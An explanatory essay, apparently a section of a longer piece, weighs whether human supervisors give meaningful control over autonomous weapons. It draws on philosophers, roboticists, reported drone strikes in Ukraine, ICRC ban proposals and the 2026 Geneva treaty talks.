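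Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) that people who work through such systems come to think in the systems' terms. The software turns human beings into data, sorts them into targets and sets the pace of work. An officer who can only approve or reject a target has little occasion to ask whether a killing is necessary. Moral agency, the capacity to make such decisions and answer for them, then weakens from lack of use. If Schwarz is right, an attentive supervisor is not enough, because the supervisor may be attending only to what the software presents as important.

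The experiments with cadets partly support this. Belgian cadets felt much less responsible for an attack when software recommended it, but their choices hardly changed. Screens can also have the opposite effect. Some drone crews have reported lasting distress after killing people they had watched for days eating meals and playing with their children. Distance seems to matter less than what the screen shows and for how long. Schwarz's claim is about years of such work, and none of these experiments lasted more than a few months. The erosion she describes is a reasonable fear, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

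### Is a supervisor even necessary?

Critics and governments alike often say they want "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, tried to say what the phrase means in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

- Tracking: the system, meaning the machine together with the people who run it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
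- Tracing: its actions trace back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understood what it could do and understood that others could rightly hold them responsible for it.

Surrender is a good test of the tracking condition. A man's raised hands are a reason not to kill him. If the drone would hit him anyway, it fails the condition, however careful the commander was at launch. Adding a supervisor helps only if that supervisor would stop the drone. An army could test this by staging surrenders in exercises, with the drone at different distances from impact, and counting how many attacks its supervisors abort.

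The tracing condition also rules out some supervisors. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready did not know that the batteries would fire, so the shootdown doesn't trace to him in the required sense. An army that punished such an officer would make him a moral crumple zone and come no closer to meeting the condition.

So a supervisor does not guarantee meaningful control, and on this theory meaningful control does not always require one. An anti-missile gun on an empty sea could meet both conditions without a supervisor, since there would rarely be a reason to hold fire and the captain who switched it on can answer for it. A drone that could reliably recognise surrender and break off its attack might meet them too.

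Many people would resist that last conclusion because they want more than the right response. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* objects that an image-recognition algorithm doesn't understand meaning, so it can make mistakes that no human would. If the aim of control is only to keep surrendering people alive, understanding matters only as far as it prevents mistakes. But if the aim is also to have every death decided by a person who understands what killing means, no improvement in the software will achieve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions concern the first aim much more than the second.

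### Judging before launch

The two conditions are consistent with many soldiers' answer that commanders can exercise moral judgment before launch, by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Cummings has come to a similar view, arguing in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that deciding in advance which targets to attack, and under what conditions, is the most meaningful control people have over offensive weapons.

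Her reason is that people on the scene judge badly. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A pilot releasing a bomb also has to fly the aircraft and watch for enemy missiles, which makes it a poor time to look for civilians. Some weapons send back video until impact, so a person has a short time to redirect them, but that person still faces time pressure and biases.

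Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with meaningful human certification, in two layers. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The makers and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon is better than a person in similar circumstances at identifying the target and responding to unexpected events. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents. In 2019 she thought that Tomahawk missiles aimed at fixed, well-mapped buildings passed her test and that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but the test still applies to any weapon proposed today.

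A moral judgment made before launch can become outdated because circumstances change afterward. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any given minute that something will happen that ought to stop the attack, such as a family arriving or a fighter surrendering. The chance that it has happened is about 5 percent after 5 minutes, 26 percent after 30 minutes, and 70 percent after two hours. A commander who limits a weapon to five minutes has therefore made a much better-informed decision than one who lets it search for targets all afternoon, even if both thought equally hard.

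Information can also be out of date before the launch. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners with faulty maps had taken it for a Yugoslav warehouse. The school in Minab had stopped being a military site years before the strike. Planners in both cases had time to deliberate but relied on wrong information. A final check by someone with current information is most useful against this kind of mistake.

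Cummings's test would catch some of these failures, since a weapon that can't recognise a surrender responds badly to an unexpected event. But nobody can test a weapon against every event that might matter. Judgment before launch seems a good substitute for a supervisor when attacks are short and few people are near, but a poor one during a long patrol over a town.

### Fear, anger and better screens

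Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, questions whether having a person decide offers much protection. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead to some unlawful killing, and that machines feel none of these. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He adds that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot that would break the laws of war as its programmers have encoded them. He expects such robots to do better than soldiers, though not to be perfect.

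The military cases give him some support. The crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado both fired partly because they feared that waiting would kill them. Human supervisors can also do wrong themselves. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, whom they could see on live video.

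But emotions also restrain people. A soldier who pities a frightened teenager may hold fire even when the law allows the shot, but a governor built from legal rules would let the shot go ahead. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that many of history's worst killings were cold and systematic, so removing emotion from killing does not make it humane. Arkin's argument best supports letting software veto a person's shot, which would prevent some killings done out of anger or fear without giving the machine the power to start an attack.

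Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, wants something similar. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His own error shows that a conscientious person with good information can also misjudge such a scene. But he could explain his decision at once, and he told his commander that he was responsible.

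Some designers reply to the sceptics that a better interface would make supervision workable. Conroy (2024), speaking on a Red Cross panel, called for detailed digital models of the battlefield, updated in real time, so that decision-makers fully understand the civilians around a target and can test the likely consequences of using force. Such models would help most before an attack, when a supervisor could learn that the house next to the target is full of people. They would also answer part of Cummings's worry, because a screen that shows people's lives is less of a buffer between the supervisor and the harm than one that shows symbols. But after a man raises his hands, the supervisor would still have only three seconds, unless the weapon can slow down or break off the attack.

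### Attacks with nobody watching

Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link to its pilot. A human on the loop needs the same link, so an army that promises to supervise every attack gives up much of the advantage of autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides have reportedly begun to use drones that attack without human supervision.

The earlier reported case was a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a swarm of ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two combatants after AI had identified the targets. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The account comes from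 the manufacturer, who had a product to promote, but if it is accurate, nobody would have seen a soldier in that field raise his hands to surrender.

In the other case, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, summarised The New York Times' investigation. Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage said the drones had cameras but no antennas, transmitted no radio signals, and carried small Nvidia computers that stored images of the terrain. They believe an operator sent each drone towards a place such as the gas station and the drone then chose its own final target, such as a propane tank. Reporters saw two similar drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

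Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that this drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," he writes. A pilot with a working link might have steered over the building, or seen the people and turned away. But a pilot might also have flown straight into the tanks, since somebody had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. So the deaths are evidence of bad judgment before launch as well as of the lack of supervision in flight.

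Such attacks still seem to be rare. Meduza reports that armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. According to Ukraine, Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. A former Ukrainian defence minister said that his country was testing systems that choose their own targets in Crimea.

### What each side would allow

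The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) wants to keep the hardest cases away from both machines and supervisors. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only certain kinds of target, such as objects that are military by nature, with limits on how long, where and on what scale they operate, so that a person can judge each specific attack. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 had argued for one in *Targeting people* (2019), partly because of concerns about biased algorithms.

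The table compares this position with Cummings's and with American policy, under which "appropriate" human judgment may come before launch.

| Weapon | ICRC | Cummings | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allowed, within limits | Allowed if it does better than people | Allowed, without special review if an operator supervises it |
| Drone that hunts for radars over a desert | Allowed, with limits on time and area | Allowed if it does better than people | Allowed after senior officials approve it |
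| Drone that picks out fighters in a town | Banned | Allowed if it does better than people, which she doubted in 2019 | Allowed after senior officials approve it |

A ban has a practical advantage over the other approaches because it depends on a weapon's target profile, which is part of its design, rather than on whether a supervisor exercised real judgment, which is hard to establish. The ICRC (2026) points out in a March paper that some of the most effective disarmament treaties banned weapons before armies used them widely, as states did with blinding lasers. States first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them completely.

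Opponents of a ban can answer that armies need autonomous drones much more than they needed blinding lasers, and that a software update could turn a legal anti-vehicle drone into an illegal one. Cummings thinks a ban would also rule out future weapons that make fewer mistakes than people.

Surrender is a problem even under the ICRC's rules, because a weapon that attacks only tanks still kills their crews, who may be climbing out to give themselves up. Also, a ban on these weapons would not cover software such as Lavender, which proposes people as targets for an officer to approve, because under the usual definition the officer makes the decision.

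### What happened in Geneva

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

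Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but on the last night the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by 3:30.

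Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Schwarz, quoted by Løvold, called it a "damp squib".

The mandate leaves open whether there will be any prohibitions, so states have not settled whether a supervisor should judge each attack or only be able to switch the weapon off. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, though neither Russia nor the United States has joined that treaty.
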